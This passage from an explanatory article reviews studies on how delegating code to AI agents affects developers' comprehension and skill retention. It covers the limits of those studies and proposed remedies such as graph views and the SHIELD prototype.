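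In Balepur and colleagues' study, most students who used the agent pasted in the requirements at least once, and those who did scored 65% on comprehension. The nine who also turned requirements into technical instructions scored 74%. Students who accepted changes file by file scored 78%, while those who accepted them by sending the next prompt scored 62%. But the students who reviewed each file had also done better on the earlier programming test. Even they scored below the chatbot users' average of roughly 84%.

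The evidence on asking for explanations conflicts. Participants who asked for them tended to score high in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, but the six students who asked Balepur and colleagues' agent to explain the code scored only 64%. People may ask because they are curious or because they are lost, and these studies cannot distinguish these reasons.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) observed ten experienced developers working on up to six tasks with GitHub Copilot. Four both passed many tests and explained their work well. These four steered the agent mostly by giving feedback on its work and seldom asked it to verify anything. The developers who most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time running tests themselves. With ten people, these patterns could be a coincidence, but they suggest that developers can direct an agent and still understand the result if they keep checking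 it themselves.

None of these habits was randomly assigned, so they may be signs of a knowledgeable programmer rather than causes of understanding. The best causal evidence comes from Balepur and colleagues' randomized experiment, in which having to write the code led to better comprehension than reviewing it.

### Whether experienced developers keep their skills

Each of these experiments took place in a single session, so they did not measure whether developers retain their skills. To measure that, researchers would have to test experienced developers without AI, have some of them use agents for months, and then test everyone again. Shen and Tamkin call for longer studies, as do Alakmeh and colleagues. Recruitment would be difficult, since many developers in METR's second trial were unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI. Even in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, a quarter to a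 third of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway.

For now, the claim that experienced developers lose skills rests on personal accounts such as Malouf's and on evidence from other fields. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the tool, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. Critics pointed out that the study was not randomised, that the patients differed between the two periods, and that the doctors performed many more examinations after the tool arrived, so a heavier workload could explain some of the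 decline. The study makes a loss of skill among experts plausible, but spotting a growth on a screen is unlike designing or repairing a program, and the study cannot show whether developers would lose their skills or how quickly.

### Older models, small tasks and skills that may become unnecessary

The experiments used models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are weaker than newer ones. Better models could widen the gap in understanding because they make fewer errors, which gives developers less reason to look at the code. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did. But better models could also narrow the gap by writing code closer to what developers expect or explaining it more clearly. Developers may also need to step in less often, so the same loss of understanding would do less harm.

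The tasks were also much smaller than a refactoring across forty files. Several of Oertel and colleagues' participants saw little difference on such short pieces of code but expected a larger difference in bigger programs. This is plausible, because a developer can read one unfamiliar method in a minute but not a whole payment system. Most of the tests also covered details. The participants in Alakmeh and colleagues' experiment and in the study *ChatGPT* sketched how the parts of a program fit together, but they numbered only 31 in total, so there is little evidence on whether developers who delegate lose track of the architecture.

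Participants had no reason to expect to see their code again, whereas professional developers often have to maintain theirs. Expecting to maintain code may protect developers' understanding of it, as advance warning of the test did in Grinschgl and colleagues' memory experiments. But developers often cannot predict which module they will have to repair. The payment developer, for example, had no reason to think anyone would ask her about rounding.

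A student in Balepur and colleagues' experiment asked "What's the point of learning all this" if AI can build the website. The student may be right about some knowledge. Developers have little need to remember function names, and Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because they expect low-level details to matter less. They tested debugging, code reading and concepts because people need these to supervise AI.

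How much developers will need such skills depends on how often they have to judge or repair an agent's work. If agents become as dependable as compilers, developers will rarely have to repair code, but they will still have to notice when the code does something they didn't want. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the agent's users predicted well what their websites would do but were worse at explaining what pieces of code were for. A developer with the same gap might notice a wrong total on an invoice but overlook an unwanted dependency on the customer database.

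### Remedies

The chatbot in Balepur and colleagues' experiment can be seen as a remedy, because it improved comprehension by making students write code. But students using it also worked more slowly and built worse websites, and students preferred the agent even though its users rated their own understanding lower. Few companies would accept slower work and worse results on everything they build in exchange for better comprehension. A developer could still write the central part of a program herself and delegate the rest, as some developers in the field studies do.

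Other remedies let the AI write the code but require people to think before they accept it. According to Mehra and colleagues, researchers have tried having learners attempt a problem before seeing the AI's solution, and having them explain generated code in their own words before they can use it. People with high comprehension scores took similar steps voluntarily, but requiring these steps interrupts the work every time.

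Another approach is to show the code as a graph. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Chou and colleagues in which 16 developers examined agent-written projects. An interface that displayed each project as a graph shifted their understanding towards the relationships between its components. This could help the payment developer more than a longer summary would, because a connection between payments and the customer database is easier to notice in a graph than in a diff of forty-three files.

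Developers also have their own methods. Seven of Oertel and colleagues' participants ask for smaller pieces of code at a time, and six spend more time studying the code they get. Seven avoid AI when they are learning something new or working on a hobby project. Alakmeh and colleagues advise junior developers to draw a map of the relevant code and draft a plan before consulting the AI, and to delegate only small steps. This approach is close to guiding. The advice is sensible, but neither study tested whether these methods improve understanding.

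Asking questions about finished code might not take long. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two people who did so took 4.5 minutes longer than the four who just had the assistant write everything, and scored 86% instead of 39%. Six people are far too few to establish that the questions caused the higher scores.

Mehra and colleagues have built a prototype called SHIELD that tries to teach developers without interrupting them. In their example, a developer asks an agent to fix how a program resends failed payment notifications. The agent replaces the fixed delay between attempts with one that grows after each failure, and records its reasons and the alternatives it considered. SHIELD picks a concept the developer may not know and adds a question about it to a list for her to answer whenever she likes. If her answer shows a gap in her understanding, she gets a short lesson and later another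 question to check what she has learned.

Mehra and colleagues have shown SHIELD to coworkers at the consultancy Accenture but have not yet tested whether anyone learns from it. SHIELD also depends on the agent's record of its reasons, which may be incomplete. The payment developer could learn from SHIELD why growing delays are useful, but not why wholesale orders round differently, unless somebody had given the agent that information.
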